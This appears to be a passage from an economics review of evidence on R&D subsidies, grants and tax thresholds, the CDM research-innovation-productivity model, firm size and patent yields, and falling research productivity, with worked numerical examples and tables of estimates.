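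Neither figure is precise. The elasticity would be 0.6 if the true effect on R&D were one standard error above the estimate, and 1.9 if it were one standard error below. The British reform is good evidence that subsidised research produced patents, but it can't establish whether a firm that doubles its R&D also doubles its patents.

The reform also let researchers look for spillovers without relying on firms' own R&D decisions. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues paired each firm near the limit with other firms that patented mainly in the same technology class and had a technological proximity to it above 0.75. Across all 157,000 pairs, the other firm's patents did not differ by whether the first firm was just below or just above the limit. But in classes with at most 200 firms, having a partner below the limit raised a firm's patents by 0.085 a year (standard error 0.033), from an average of 0.286.

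One firm is more likely to matter in a small field, so the pattern makes sense. But Dechezleprêtre and colleagues chose the dividing line of 200 after seeing where the effects were positive, which may exaggerate the result. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Per pound of R&D, a single partner gained 22 to 40% as much as the firm itself, depending on the method. Firms in these small classes had 46 partners on average, so even the lower figure implies total spillovers about ten times as large as the firm's own gain. In the appendix, an estimate based on the combined R&D of all related firms is 1.5 times the firm's own gain, but it is not statistically significant in the most demanding version.

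### Relabelling at Chinese thresholds

A 2008 reform in China gave firms a much stronger reason to exaggerate their R&D. Firms could pay 15% tax on their profits instead of 25% if their R&D exceeded a set share of sales. The share was 3, 4 or 6%, and was higher for smaller firms. Economists call such a threshold a notch, because crossing it changes the tax on all of a firm's profits.

A firm with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and R&D of 3.9 million would fall just short of a threshold set at 4% of sales. Reporting another 0.1 million of R&D would save it about 1 million in tax, so it has a strong incentive to relabel office expenses as research. In Britain, a profitable small firm that relabelled £100 of ordinary costs as R&D in 2009 would have saved £21.

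Firms choose how much R&D to report, so simply comparing those on either side of the Chinese threshold would be misleading. Many of the firms just above it were especially keen to get the tax cut, perhaps because they were unusually profitable. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) therefore modelled this choice and fitted the model to tax records. They found a large increase in reported R&D and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of the reported total. An earlier summary by Chen and colleagues (2017) describes how some firms reclassified administrative expenses as R&D.

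Chen and colleagues find that the rest of the research raised firms' productivity. They estimate that doubling a firm's R&D would raise its productivity by 9%, an elasticity of about 0.12. This is a little above the 0.08 typical of ordinary productivity regressions.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested for relabelling in Britain by checking whether other costs fell when R&D rose. They found no fall in administrative costs outside R&D, but the estimate has a standard error of about £1.2 million, so the test could not have detected relabelling even if it explained the whole £63,400 increase in R&D. The increase in patents is better evidence of real research, because relabelling an office expense does not produce an invention. Some of the extra R&D could still have been relabelled. If a quarter of it was, an estimated elasticity of patents with respect to R&D of 0.9 would correspond to a true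 one of 1.2.

### Grants to firms and scientists

Grant competitions create a cut-off when officials rank the applicants and fund them in order until the money runs out. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied US Department of Energy grants to small energy firms under the Small Business Innovation Research programme. The data cover 5,021 ranked applications from 4,545 firms in 428 competitions held between 1995 and 2013, according to slides from the US National Academies. A typical competition had 10 or 11 applicants and one or two winners.

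Howell compared firms ranked just above and just below the cut-off for an early-stage grant. The grant, typically about $150,000, raised a firm's citation-weighted patents by at least 30%, according to a review by the National Academies. An early version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), found that the grant also raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

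Howell concluded that the money itself helped firms to build and test prototypes, and found little evidence that investors treated the grant as a sign of quality. The effects were stronger for young firms, first-time winners and firms short of finance. Second-stage grants of around $1 million had only a small effect on patents and none on venture capital. A small first grant may therefore be worth much more per dollar than a large later one, although the second-stage comparison covers only firms that had already won and chose to apply again. These are effects of winning a grant, and converting them into an elasticity would require figures for total R&D, which young private firms rarely publish.

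The effect of a grant can depend on the terms of the competition. Howell and others, in a study first released in 2021, examined US Air Force grants in the same programme. They found that firms gained from winning "open" competitions, in which they proposed their own technology, but that winning a conventional competition, in which the Air Force specified what it wanted, had no measurable effect on patents or venture capital.

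Public science can also lead to private patents, but its effect is hard to measure because governments and companies tend to invest in the same promising fields. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat addressed this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2005. Committees organised by scientific field rank the applications, but the money comes from institutes organised by disease. A proposal ranked tenth by its committee may be funded at an institute with few strong applications that year and rejected at another. Some combinations of disease and scientific field therefore receive more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise.

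Azoulay and colleagues linked grants to patents through the scientific articles that the patents cited. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or one for every $3.7 million. This is close to the British cost of about $3 million per patent, but the comparison is rough because the NIH figure counts only private patents that followed from public science, and a drug patent may be worth far more than an average British one. More than half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the NIH money was meant for, so counting only patents for the same disease would have missed much of the benefit.

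*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (2022), by Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan, measures how widely the benefits of the energy grants spread. Some American states automatically add money to a firm's federal grant, so two firms that win equal federal grants can receive different totals depending on their state. A field receives a windfall when its winners happen to be in these states. Myers and Lanahan test whether other inventors in that field and related ones then patent more.

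For every patent that the grant winners produced, others produced three more. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* still cited this ratio in 2026. About 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States. The ratio can include knowledge that inventors picked up in conversation, because it does not depend on citations. It depends on the assumption that matching states did not help the same technologies in other ways. It applies to small energy firms, whose discoveries may be easier for others to use than those of a company that keeps its methods secret.

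### Why the estimates differ

Researchers who study rules that affect particular firms often find that R&D responds strongly to its cost. Nirupama Rao, for example, studied changes in the US federal tax credit, and Ajay Agrawal, Carlos Rosell and Timothy Simcoe studied a 2004 Canadian reform that helped small firms. Researchers who use national or industry data usually find a much weaker response. Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the gap in *How effective are R&D tax incentives*, using data for 19 OECD countries over 2000–21.

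| Study | Setting | Elasticity of R&D with respect to its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen | Nine countries | 0.1 in the short run, almost 1 in the long run |
| Rao | US federal tax credit | 2 |
| Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe | Small Canadian firms | 0.7 to 4.6 |
| Guceri and Liu | British reform, before and after | 1.6 |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | British size limit | 2.6, later revised to 4.1 |
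| Appelt and colleagues | 19 countries, total R&D | 0.5 |

Part of the explanation is that many firms do not claim the relief. In the average country and industry, fewer than half of the firms doing R&D received any. A study that assumes they all did overstates how much the cost of research fell, and so understates how strongly firms respond. Taking actual claims into account raised the estimated elasticities by about 60%.

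The other part is firm size. Appelt and colleagues found an elasticity above 1.5 for small and medium-sized firms that spent relatively little on research. It was lower by 1.1 for large firms and by 0.8 for research-intensive ones, so firms that were both large and research-intensive hardly responded. Such firms do much of all business R&D. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees did 88% of it in 2020. If small firms do 20% of a country's research and have an elasticity of 2, while large firms do 80% and have an elasticity of 0.1, the country's elasticity is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.48, even though most firms respond strongly.

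Economists can go wrong when they use a threshold study to judge a whole policy. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated that British business R&D would have been about 14% lower in 2006–11 without tax relief. They applied an elasticity of 4.0 to all small firms and 1.4, the bottom of their confidence interval, to large ones. But these estimates come from firms near the €86 million asset limit, so they aren't evidence about a company with assets of €10 billion. If Appelt and colleagues are right about large research-intensive firms, the 14% is too high. They estimate that a dollar of relief adds about 60 cents of R&D on average, while Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated roughly two dollars for Britain.

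Firms near a threshold can also differ from other firms in what they get from research. For the same British firms, an ordinary regression gives an elasticity of patents with respect to R&D of 0.24, or only 0.04 after controlling for earlier patents. Using the size limit as an instrument raises these estimates to 0.65 and 0.5. In older samples of larger firms, ordinary within-firm estimates were 0.3 to 0.6.

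Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think shortage of credit explains why the instrument gives higher estimates. A firm that can borrow freely should carry out its best projects first, so a tax break would add projects worse than its average one. A firm short of cash may have good projects it can't yet fund. In industries where firms held little cash relative to their capital, being below the limit added 0.113 patents a year, compared with 0.001 in other industries. The British result therefore applies mainly to firms with limited access to credit, and the reform took effect during a financial crisis.

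Measurement error in yearly R&D probably also contributes to the gap, because it pulls ordinary estimates towards zero. Using a change in tax rules as an instrument avoids this bias, since the change is unrelated to the errors.

The study's short period could bias the estimated elasticity in either direction. Patents rose in 2009, the first full year of the new rules, which is very soon for new research to have produced them. Some firms may have used the money to patent inventions they already had, which would make the elasticity too high. Missing the inventions that take ten years to develop would make it too low, and relabelling also lowers it. A difference between an experimental estimate and one from an ordinary regression therefore doesn't by itself show which is closer to the truth.

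### From single firms to national budgets

A comparison between firms can't detect effects common to all of them, such as higher wages for scientists. If firms just above the limit learn from those just below it, the difference will understate the benefit. The British reform was also modest. It let some firms carry out one more project, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if a country doubled all its research and had to find twice as many scientists and good ideas.

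Some researchers therefore study large changes in government spending. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used defence R&D, which often rises or falls for military reasons. Some industries, such as aerospace, depend on it much more than others. If a country's defence research budget doubles after a terrorist attack, aerospace will gain far more government money than the food industry, for reasons unrelated to either industry's prospects. Moretti and colleagues used this difference as an instrument for government-funded R&D in data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms.

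Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to 5 to 6% more privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm, so public money attracted private research instead of replacing it. Employment of researchers also rose, which means the extra spending did not go entirely into higher wages. Productivity increased as well. Because the study compares industries with one another, its estimates exclude anything that affects a whole country equally.

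Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied the whole American economy in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They went through the history of research budgets at five federal agencies since the Second World War and picked out large changes that were not a response to the state of the economy. After an increase in non-defence research, innovation rose, and business productivity rose after many years. They estimated the return at 150 to 300%, and a later version of the paper narrowed this to 140 to 210%.

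These returns are far higher than the 20 to 30% typical of private R&D, partly because government R&D capital is small relative to the economy. If that capital equals 5% of output and the elasticity of output with respect to it is 0.1, the return is 0.1/0.05 = 200%. The estimate also includes spillovers to every American business. However, it relies on a limited number of large budget changes in one country, and productivity can change for many other reasons in the decade or more after each one.

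Fieldhouse and Mertens found no comparable productivity gain from defence research, although Moretti and colleagues found that it raised productivity. Both could be right if defence spending helps the industries that receive it but draws scientists away from other industries. A comparison between industries would then show a gain even if the country as a whole had none.

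## Linking R&D, innovation and productivity in one model

A regression of productivity on R&D may show that a firm gained little from its research, but not whether the research found nothing or the firm failed to profit from what it found. Crépon, Duguet and Mairesse (1998), in *Research, Innovation, and Productivity*, separated these explanations by combining the patent and productivity regressions in one model, in which research leads to innovation and innovation raises productivity. Economists call it the CDM model, after its authors' initials. It had no immediate impact, mostly because few countries had good data on firms' innovations. Lööf, Mairesse and Mohnen (2016), in *CDM 20 Years After*, report that researchers have since applied it in over 40 countries.

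### What firms tell the surveys

Most of these data come from innovation surveys, such as the European Union's Community Innovation Survey. Statistical agencies ask firms whether they introduced a new or significantly improved product or process in the past three years, and what share of sales comes from products introduced in that time. The answers cover unpatented inventions, including those of firms with no R&D budget.

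Firms' answers to innovation surveys are also subjective. A product can count as new if it is new only to the firm, so a firm may answer "yes" for either an imitation or a breakthrough. Hall (2011), in *Innovation and Productivity*, cites an American count of innovations from 1982, in which over 85% were modest improvements to existing products and none created a new market.

Yes-or-no answers also make large firms look more innovative than they are. If each division of a company has a 20% chance of introducing something new in three years, a firm with five divisions has a 67% chance of answering yes, compared with 20% for a firm with one. Hall and many other researchers therefore prefer the share of sales from new products, although it doesn't measure new processes.

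### Four equations

Griffith, Huergo and colleagues (2006), in *Innovation and Productivity across Four European Countries*, used a simple version of the model:

1. Whether the firm reports R&D. It does so if a·w + ε > c. Here w stands for characteristics such as size and industry, a for their weights, ε for unobserved influences and c for a threshold.
2. How much it spends. The logarithm of R&D per employee is r = b·z + e, where z is another list of characteristics, including whether the firm cooperates with others on innovation. Economists observe r only for firms that report R&D.
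3. Whether it innovates. The tendency to innovate is g = γr̂ + d·x + u, where r̂ is the spending predicted by the second equation and x covers other influences, such as ways of protecting inventions. A probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, converts this tendency into a probability.
4. How productive it is. The logarithm of sales per employee is y = πk + θĝ + v, where k is investment per employee, a substitute for physical capital, and ĝ is the innovation predicted by the third equation.

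Suppose a firm reports no R&D, but firms with its characteristics would be expected to spend €2,000 per employee. If that expected spending gives it a 35% chance of introducing a new product and θ is 0.06, its expected productivity is about 2% (0.35 × 0.06) higher than if it had no chance of innovating.

Griffith and colleagues assigned a predicted R&D figure to firms that reported none, because workers at these firms may still spend part of the day improving a process without anyone recording it as research. This assumes that R&D leads to innovation in the same way whether or not a firm reports it.

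They estimated the first two equations together to correct for selection bias. The correlation between the error terms ε and e was 0.37 in France and 0.82 in the UK, so firms that were unexpectedly likely to do research also tended to spend unexpectedly large amounts on it. Predictions of R&D spending based only on firms that do R&D would therefore be too high for firms that don't.

The predicted values also reduce simultaneity bias. A firm's actual R&D budget may be high because its research is going well, but r̂ depends only on the firm's recorded characteristics. Using r̂ removes the bias only if those characteristics are unrelated to the firm's unobserved ability to innovate.

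### The original French estimates

Crépon and colleagues studied French manufacturers in the late 1980s and measured innovation by European patents or by the share of sales from new products. Hall puts the sample at about 5,000 innovating firms. Firms were more likely to do research if they were larger, were more diversified or had a higher market share. Among those that did research, research capital was proportional to firm size.

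The elasticity of labour productivity with respect to the share of innovative sales was 0.065, with a standard error of 0.015. According to an online summary of the paper, *R&D, innovation and firm productivity*, the elasticity with respect to research capital was about 1 for patents and 0.43 for innovative sales. The summary also reports an elasticity of productivity with respect to patents of 0.13, or 0.09 after controlling for workforce skills.

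Multiplying the effect of research on innovation by the effect of innovation on productivity gives the effect of research on productivity. When innovation is measured by patents, the elasticity is 1 × 0.09 = 0.09, close to the 0.08 typical of direct regressions. When it is measured by innovative sales, the elasticity is 0.43 × 0.065 = 0.03. The result therefore depends heavily on how economists measure innovation.

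### Four countries compared

Griffith and colleagues used the Community Innovation Survey for 1998–2000, covering manufacturers with at least 20 employees. The last row of the table is the effect of R&D on each type of innovation times that innovation's effect on productivity, summed over the two types. For France this is 0.440 × 0.060 + 0.303 × 0.069 = 0.047.

| | France | Germany | Spain | UK |
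|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in sample | 3,625 | 1,123 | 3,588 | 1,904 |
| Share doing R&D continuously | 35% | 40% | 21% | 27% |
| Share with a new product | 45% | 55% | 34% | 29% |
| Effect of log R&D per employee on the chance of a new product | 0.440 | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| The same for a new process | 0.303 | 0.260 | 0.281 | 0.161 |
| Effect of a new product on log productivity | 0.060 | −0.053 | 0.176 | 0.055 |
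| Standard error of that effect | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| Effect of a new process on log productivity | 0.069 | 0.022 | −0.038 | 0.029 |
| Standard error of that effect | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| Implied elasticity of productivity with respect to R&D | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In both Germany and the UK, firms with 10% more R&D per employee were 2.6 percentage points more likely to introduce a new product. But new products were associated with higher productivity only in the UK. A direct regression of productivity on R&D would have shown a weak return in Germany, whereas modelling innovation and productivity as separate stages suggests that German firms readily turned R&D into new products but gained little productivity from them.

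Other evidence weakens that reading of Germany. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found better results for German firms, and Hall lists an elasticity of 0.27 with respect to innovative sales for knowledge-intensive German manufacturers in the same years.

Griffith and colleagues also stress that all their estimates are correlations from a single period. For example, German firms with national funding for innovation were 41 percentage points more likely to do R&D continuously. The funding may have caused some of that research, but firms already doing research were more likely to apply for it.

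### How an error passes through the stages

Imagine that the true elasticity of innovative sales with respect to R&D is 0.4, and that of productivity with respect to innovative sales is 0.1. A firm with 10% more R&D then has about 4% more innovative sales and 0.4% higher productivity, an overall elasticity of 0.04. Two kinds of error would change the estimates in different ways:

| Elasticity | Truth | Generous survey answers | Exporters more productive anyway |
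|---|---|---|---|
| R&D to innovative sales | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Innovative sales to productivity | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| R&D to productivity | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

In the second column of figures, firms with more R&D are quicker to call a small improvement a new product, so they report 6% more innovative sales instead of 4%. Their productivity is still only 0.4% higher, so the next stage gives 0.4/6 = 0.067. The two errors cancel when the estimates are multiplied to get the total effect, but firms appear better at inventing and worse at profiting than they are. An economist who combined the 0.6 with a correct 0.1 from another study would get a total of 0.06, which is 50% above the true 0.04.

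In the last column, the firms with 10% more predicted R&D are exporters, which are 1% more productive for reasons unrelated to innovation. The economist observes a productivity gap of 1.4% and attributes all of it to these firms' 4% higher innovative sales, which gives an elasticity of 0.35.

Ordinary sampling error accumulates too. If the two true elasticities were estimated with independent standard errors of 0.1 and 0.03, their product would be 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.016. Researchers who treat predicted values as data will understate this uncertainty. One remedy is bootstrapping, or repeating the whole estimation on many random resamples of the firms.

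To separate the stages of the model, economists need variables that affect one stage but have no direct effect on the next. Griffith and colleagues included a firm's focus on international markets in the R&D equation but left it out of the innovation and productivity equations. This exclusion is questionable because exporters may get ideas from foreign customers, and productive firms are more likely to export in the first place.

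Theory rarely determines which variables to leave out of each equation. In *R&D and Productivity: A Re-examination in Light of the Innovation Surveys*, a preliminary draft, Mairesse and Mohnen (2003) made some of these choices based on earlier estimates of their own model. Pressure to cut costs had predicted new processes but not new products, so they left it out of the product equation. The model then passed a statistical test of its restrictions, but this is weaker support for them because some were chosen using the same data.

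The questionnaires create another difficulty because, in France, Germany and Spain, only firms with innovation activities answered the detailed questions, such as whether suppliers were an important source of information. In the four-country study, firms that called suppliers an important source were 24 to 41 percentage points more likely to have a new process. Some of this link probably comes from the survey design, because firms with no innovation activities could not give that answer.

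Most surveys draw a new sample each time. Hall mentions two British waves, one with 1,596 manufacturers and the other with 4,567. Only 509 manufacturers appeared in both. Most CDM studies therefore cannot include a separate constant for each firm, so their estimates still contain the effects of permanent advantages such as good management.

### What the replications found

In Hall's 2011 survey of 25 papers, the results were most consistent for innovative sales. The elasticity of productivity with respect to their share was mostly 0.09 to 0.13 in Western Europe, and 0.23 to 0.29 in high-technology or knowledge-intensive sectors. At 0.11, a firm that doubled the share would be about 8% more productive. (Hall gives 11%, which is accurate only for small changes.)

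Estimates based on yes-or-no answers varied far more. For French manufacturers in the same survey wave, the coefficient on a new process was 0.07 in Griffith and colleagues' study and 0.41 in another that used value added and a different estimation method. Across countries it ranged from −0.43 to 0.45. Hall concluded that the gains came mainly from new products. A new process lets a firm cut its prices, so its sales may rise little even if it produces much more.

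Mairesse, Mohnen and Notten (2025), in *Innovation and Productivity*, reviewed studies from 2013–2023, about three-quarters of which used or extended the CDM model. They also found a positive link between innovation and productivity, in small and large firms and in rich and emerging countries. But many of the newer studies found that productivity depended more on new processes than on new products, the opposite of Hall's conclusion. Firms often introduce both together, and yes-or-no survey answers measure each badly, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. The overall link is therefore much better established than the separate effects of products and processes.

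The size of the link is less certain, because studies that follow the same firms over time tend to find a smaller one. Researchers also disagree about its direction. Raymond, Mairesse and colleagues (2013) used three survey waves for Dutch and French manufacturers and found that innovation led to productivity but not the reverse. A later study of Argentina and Mexico found that already productive firms were more likely to innovate.

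### Firms that choose R&D by its expected payoff

The first two CDM equations describe which firms do research but don't explain why. In a dynamic structural model, a firm invests in R&D if it expects the investment to raise its profits over many years by more than it costs.

Suppose an innovation adds €1 million to a firm's profit in the first year, the gain shrinks by 10% a year, and the firm discounts the future at 5%. The innovation is then worth €1 million / (1 − 0.9/1.05) = €7 million. If R&D raises the chance of innovating from 20% to 80%, its expected benefit is 0.6 × €7 million = €4.2 million. A firm will therefore continue R&D if keeping its existing laboratory running costs €2 million, but will not start if setting one up costs €5 million. Economists can infer these costs, which no survey records, from which firms start, continue and stop R&D.

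Bee Yan Aw, Mark Roberts and Daniel Yi Xu (2011) applied this approach to Taiwanese electronics plants, which could choose to do R&D, export, or both. Each activity raised future productivity, and more productive plants were more likely to do either. In their simulations, a larger export market led plants to do more R&D and gradually raised their productivity.

Bettina Peters, Mark Roberts, Van Anh Vuong and Helmut Fryges (2017) put the CDM stages into such a model for German firms. In it, research may not produce an innovation, and an innovation may not raise productivity. According to Mairesse and colleagues, 22% of firms innovated without doing R&D, while 10 to 20% of those with R&D did not innovate, depending on the industry. New products raised productivity in high-technology industries, and new processes did so in the others. Productivity was highly persistent, which makes research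 more attractive to firms that are already productive.

Later studies used the same framework to compare firms. German exporters earned a higher return on R&D than other firms, and financially strong firms were more likely to turn research into innovations. Among Chinese high-technology manufacturers, starting R&D cost about ten times as much as continuing it.

Because these models include the firm's decision to invest, they can simulate the effect of a subsidy, which the basic CDM equations cannot. But they infer the cost of research by assuming that managers forecast its payoff correctly. If managers are too optimistic, they will invest in projects that are not worth the money, and the economist will conclude that research is cheaper than it is.

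### Digital technology and AI

Some researchers have added information technology to R&D as a second input. In Italian data, R&D contributed more to innovation and information technology contributed more to productivity, with no significant evidence that each made the other more effective. A study of ten European countries found that the link between innovation and productivity weakened after controlling for employees' broadband access, so a model that omits digital investment may overstate the effect of innovation on productivity. The study did not correct for the possibility that productive firms adopt broadband sooner.

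Czarnitzki and others (2023) found that German firms that used AI were more productive. To deal with reverse causation, they predicted AI use from how common it was in the firm's sector, the firm's past spending on innovation and employees' resistance to new ideas. These are weak grounds for a causal claim, because past spending on innovation and a workforce that welcomes change can each raise productivity without AI.

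## Testing for returns to scale and falling research productivity

"Diminishing returns to research" can mean that large firms get less from an R&D dollar than small firms do, that a given firm gets less from each dollar as it expands, or that a whole field gets less from the same effort over time. These can occur separately. For example, if small firms get twice as many patents per dollar as large ones, and neither rate changes for 50 years, research productivity differs by firm size but has not fallen in the field as a whole.

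### Do large firms get less per dollar?

Bound, Cummins and colleagues (1984), in *Who Does R&D and Who Patents?*, studied 2,582 American manufacturers in 1976. They let the elasticity of patents with respect to R&D vary with the size of the budget, and the result depended on the estimation method. Their coefficients imply these elasticities:

| R&D budget | OLS on log patents | Negative binomial | Poisson | Nonlinear least squares |
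|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| $10 million | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Poisson and nonlinear least squares give more weight to the largest firms, which got relatively few patents per dollar, so these methods indicate diminishing returns at the top. Griliches describes the other two methods as implying increasing returns. That is true of OLS for budgets above about $40 million, but the negative binomial elasticity is below 1 at every size. It rises with the budget, yet patents still grow less than in proportion to R&D. (Bound and colleagues give its range as 0.55 to 0.66, but their coefficients imply 0.53 to 0.75.)

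Bound and colleagues divided the firms at $2 million of R&D because one curve could not fit budgets from $30,000 to $1.3 billion. Griliches gives the average elasticity of patents with respect to R&D as 0.44 below $2 million and 1.04 above it. At those elasticities, ten times the budget would bring 2.8 times the patents among small research programmes and 11 times among large ones. The higher estimate falls to 0.8 if firms without patents get a separate constant. Bound and colleagues tentatively concluded that returns were nearly constant above $2 million and began to decrease somewhere above $100 million. But the decrease may start earlier, because the three methods other than OLS already gave elasticities of 0.59 to 0.72 at $100 million.

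The high patent rate of small firms could come from how they were selected. The sample contained only companies that interested investors. These included two-thirds of American manufacturers with at least 1,000 employees but only 0.15% of those with fewer than ten. Suppose 1,000 small firms spend $100,000 each on research and 100 of them get one patent each, or one patent per $1 million. If the stock market lists only 20 of these firms, all from the successful 100, an economist studying listed firms will find ten patents per $1 million. Most large firms are listed whether or not their recent research succeeded.

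Small firms also do more research that they don't report as R&D. In Italian data that Griliches cites, 36% of inventors at firms with fewer than 100 employees worked in production and quality control, compared with 11% at firms with more than 1,000. Leaving out their work understates small firms' research spending per patent. Incomplete matching of patents to firms may have added to the bias. Bound and colleagues could not match about a third of domestic corporate patents, and some of these patents probably belonged to subsidiaries of large companies.

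Later evidence suggests that the difference is at least partly real. Clancy and Dyèvre, in *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, review studies that count innovations in trade journals, newspapers and shops. These studies also tend to find that larger firms produce fewer innovations relative to their size. In a US survey of more than 40,000 firms, 69% of those with sales above $1 billion rated patents as important, compared with 24% of those with sales below $10 million. This counts against Griliches's suggestion that small firms might patent more eagerly because their survival depends on it. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Product Innovations by Young and Small Firms* (2019) found that small listed firms' advantage per R&D dollar shrinks as they age. This could mean that young firms are better at research, or that they reach the stock market only after an early success.

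### Why a large firm might accept a lower yield

Large firms spend about the same share of sales on R&D as small ones, which seems odd if they get less from each dollar of it. *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) explains this by cost spreading, in which a large firm can apply each discovery to more output.

Suppose a carmaker has five possible projects, each costing $1 million. A successful project yields one patent and saves $20 on every car. The chances of success are 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 4%. If the carmaker sells 100,000 cars, a success is worth $2 million, so only the first two projects are worth their cost. If it sells a million cars, a success is worth $20 million, so it carries out the first four.

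| | Small carmaker | Large carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $2 million | $4 million |
| Expected patents | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Patents per $1 million | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Expected savings per dollar of research | $1.50 | $9.50 |

The large firm gets fewer patents per dollar because it also carries out less promising projects, but it earns far more from its research. Griliches argued that if size reduced the returns to R&D, large firms could avoid the loss by splitting up. In this example, splitting the large carmaker into ten would raise patents per dollar but waste money, because each part would repeat the same two projects and none would try the third.

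The argument assumes that firms profit from inventions mainly through their own sales. A small carmaker that could license its discovery to the whole industry would value it as highly as a large one does. In a companion paper, *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries*, Cohen and Klepper (1996) argue that new production methods are harder to sell separately than new products and lead to less growth. Large firms therefore have more reason to work on production methods. Clancy points out in *Big firms have different incentives* that these methods are harder for outsiders to observe. Counting new products would then miss much of what large firms achieve.

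Large firms also do more incremental research. Clancy and Dyèvre describe a 2018 study by Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr, in which larger firms devoted less of their R&D to businesses where they had no existing revenue and cited their own patents more. Among firms with one patent in 1995, 9% of citations to recent patents went to the firm's own work, compared with nearly a third among firms with over 100. Large firms have more patents of their own to cite, but that did not fully explain the difference. Argente and others (2023) found that the largest consumer goods firms introduced new products, relative to their existing range, at a rate about 50% lower than the smallest firms did, and over 80% lower after adjusting for quality. These findings are compatible with cost spreading, because improving an existing product can be the most profitable choice for a firm with millions of customers.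 But they suggest that a patent from a large firm is less likely to open a new line of research.

### Does a firm get less when it expands?

The usual within-firm elasticities of 0.3 to 0.6 suggest diminishing returns, though measurement error could explain them. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links patents to census records of all American private employers and finds that the within-firm elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48 between 1977 and 2016. Doubling a firm's R&D would have increased its patents by about 20% at the start of the period and 39% at the end.

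Both elasticities are below 1, so expansion still appears to bring diminishing returns, but less strongly than before. Fort and colleagues do not claim that the estimates are causal. They argue that outside events that raise R&D and patents together could produce the increase only if those events became stronger over time. More accurate R&D figures could also produce it. The R&D surveys mostly cover large manufacturers, so they also measured research by firms' payrolls, including laboratory payrolls, and again found generally flat or rising elasticities.

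### Does a field get less over time?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined whole fields. (Bloom and Van Reenen also worked on the study of technological neighbours and market rivals, but with a different co-author.) They defined

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

where the effective number is R&D spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2% a year and it now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

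The growth rate in this definition is proportional. Suppose a fixed team of plant breeders adds two bushels an acre to corn yields every year. That is 2% growth when yields are 100 bushels and 1% when they are 200, so research productivity halves even though the team adds as many bushels as before. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose this measure because many growth theories assume that research productivity is constant, which implies that a subsidy that permanently adds researchers would permanently raise the growth rate.

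They found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked. The 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, gives these rates:

| Case | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | TFP growth | 5.1% |
| Computer chips since the early 1970s | Transistors per chip | 6.8% |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Yields | About 5% |
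| Cancer and heart disease | Lower mortality | About 5% |
| Listed American firms | Firm growth | About 10% on average |

Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of this fall reflects the rise in effort, since TFP growth fell by less than half.

The study needed both national data and narrow cases because either alone could mislead. National research productivity could fall simply because the economy had more products, with the same number of researchers working on each. That can't be the whole explanation, since productivity also fell within the narrow cases. But research on each product could also become less productive while people kept inventing new kinds of product. National research productivity should then have stayed steady, but it fell.

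A faster yearly fall doesn't necessarily mean that a field is running out of ideas faster. A common equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. If β is positive, progress gets harder as technology advances. Research productivity is constant only if λ is 1 and β is 0.

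Chip density grew by about 35% a year, and keeping that rate steady required research effort to grow by 6.8% a year. If λ is 1, β is 6.8/35 = 0.19, so each doubling of density reduces research productivity by only 13%. It falls quickly per year because density doubles every two years. (The ratio of the two growth rates the other way up, 35/6.8 or about 5, is the return to research effort, which researchers have also estimated for AI.)

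The same figures also fit λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, in which case half of the fall comes from crowding more researchers into the field at once. Steady trends cannot separate the two causes. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites two meta-analyses that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs and only weak diminishing returns to the stock of ideas.

### Is growth a good measure of ideas?

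The main recent objection is that slow growth need not mean a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues found that between 1977 and 2017, patents per real R&D dollar rose across all American firms but fell among listed firms, the group that Bloom and colleagues had used. Counts weighted by citations or limited to breakthroughs rose in both groups. A firm's patent growth also predicted its growth in sales per worker about as well at the end of the period as at the start, while other influences on growth weakened.

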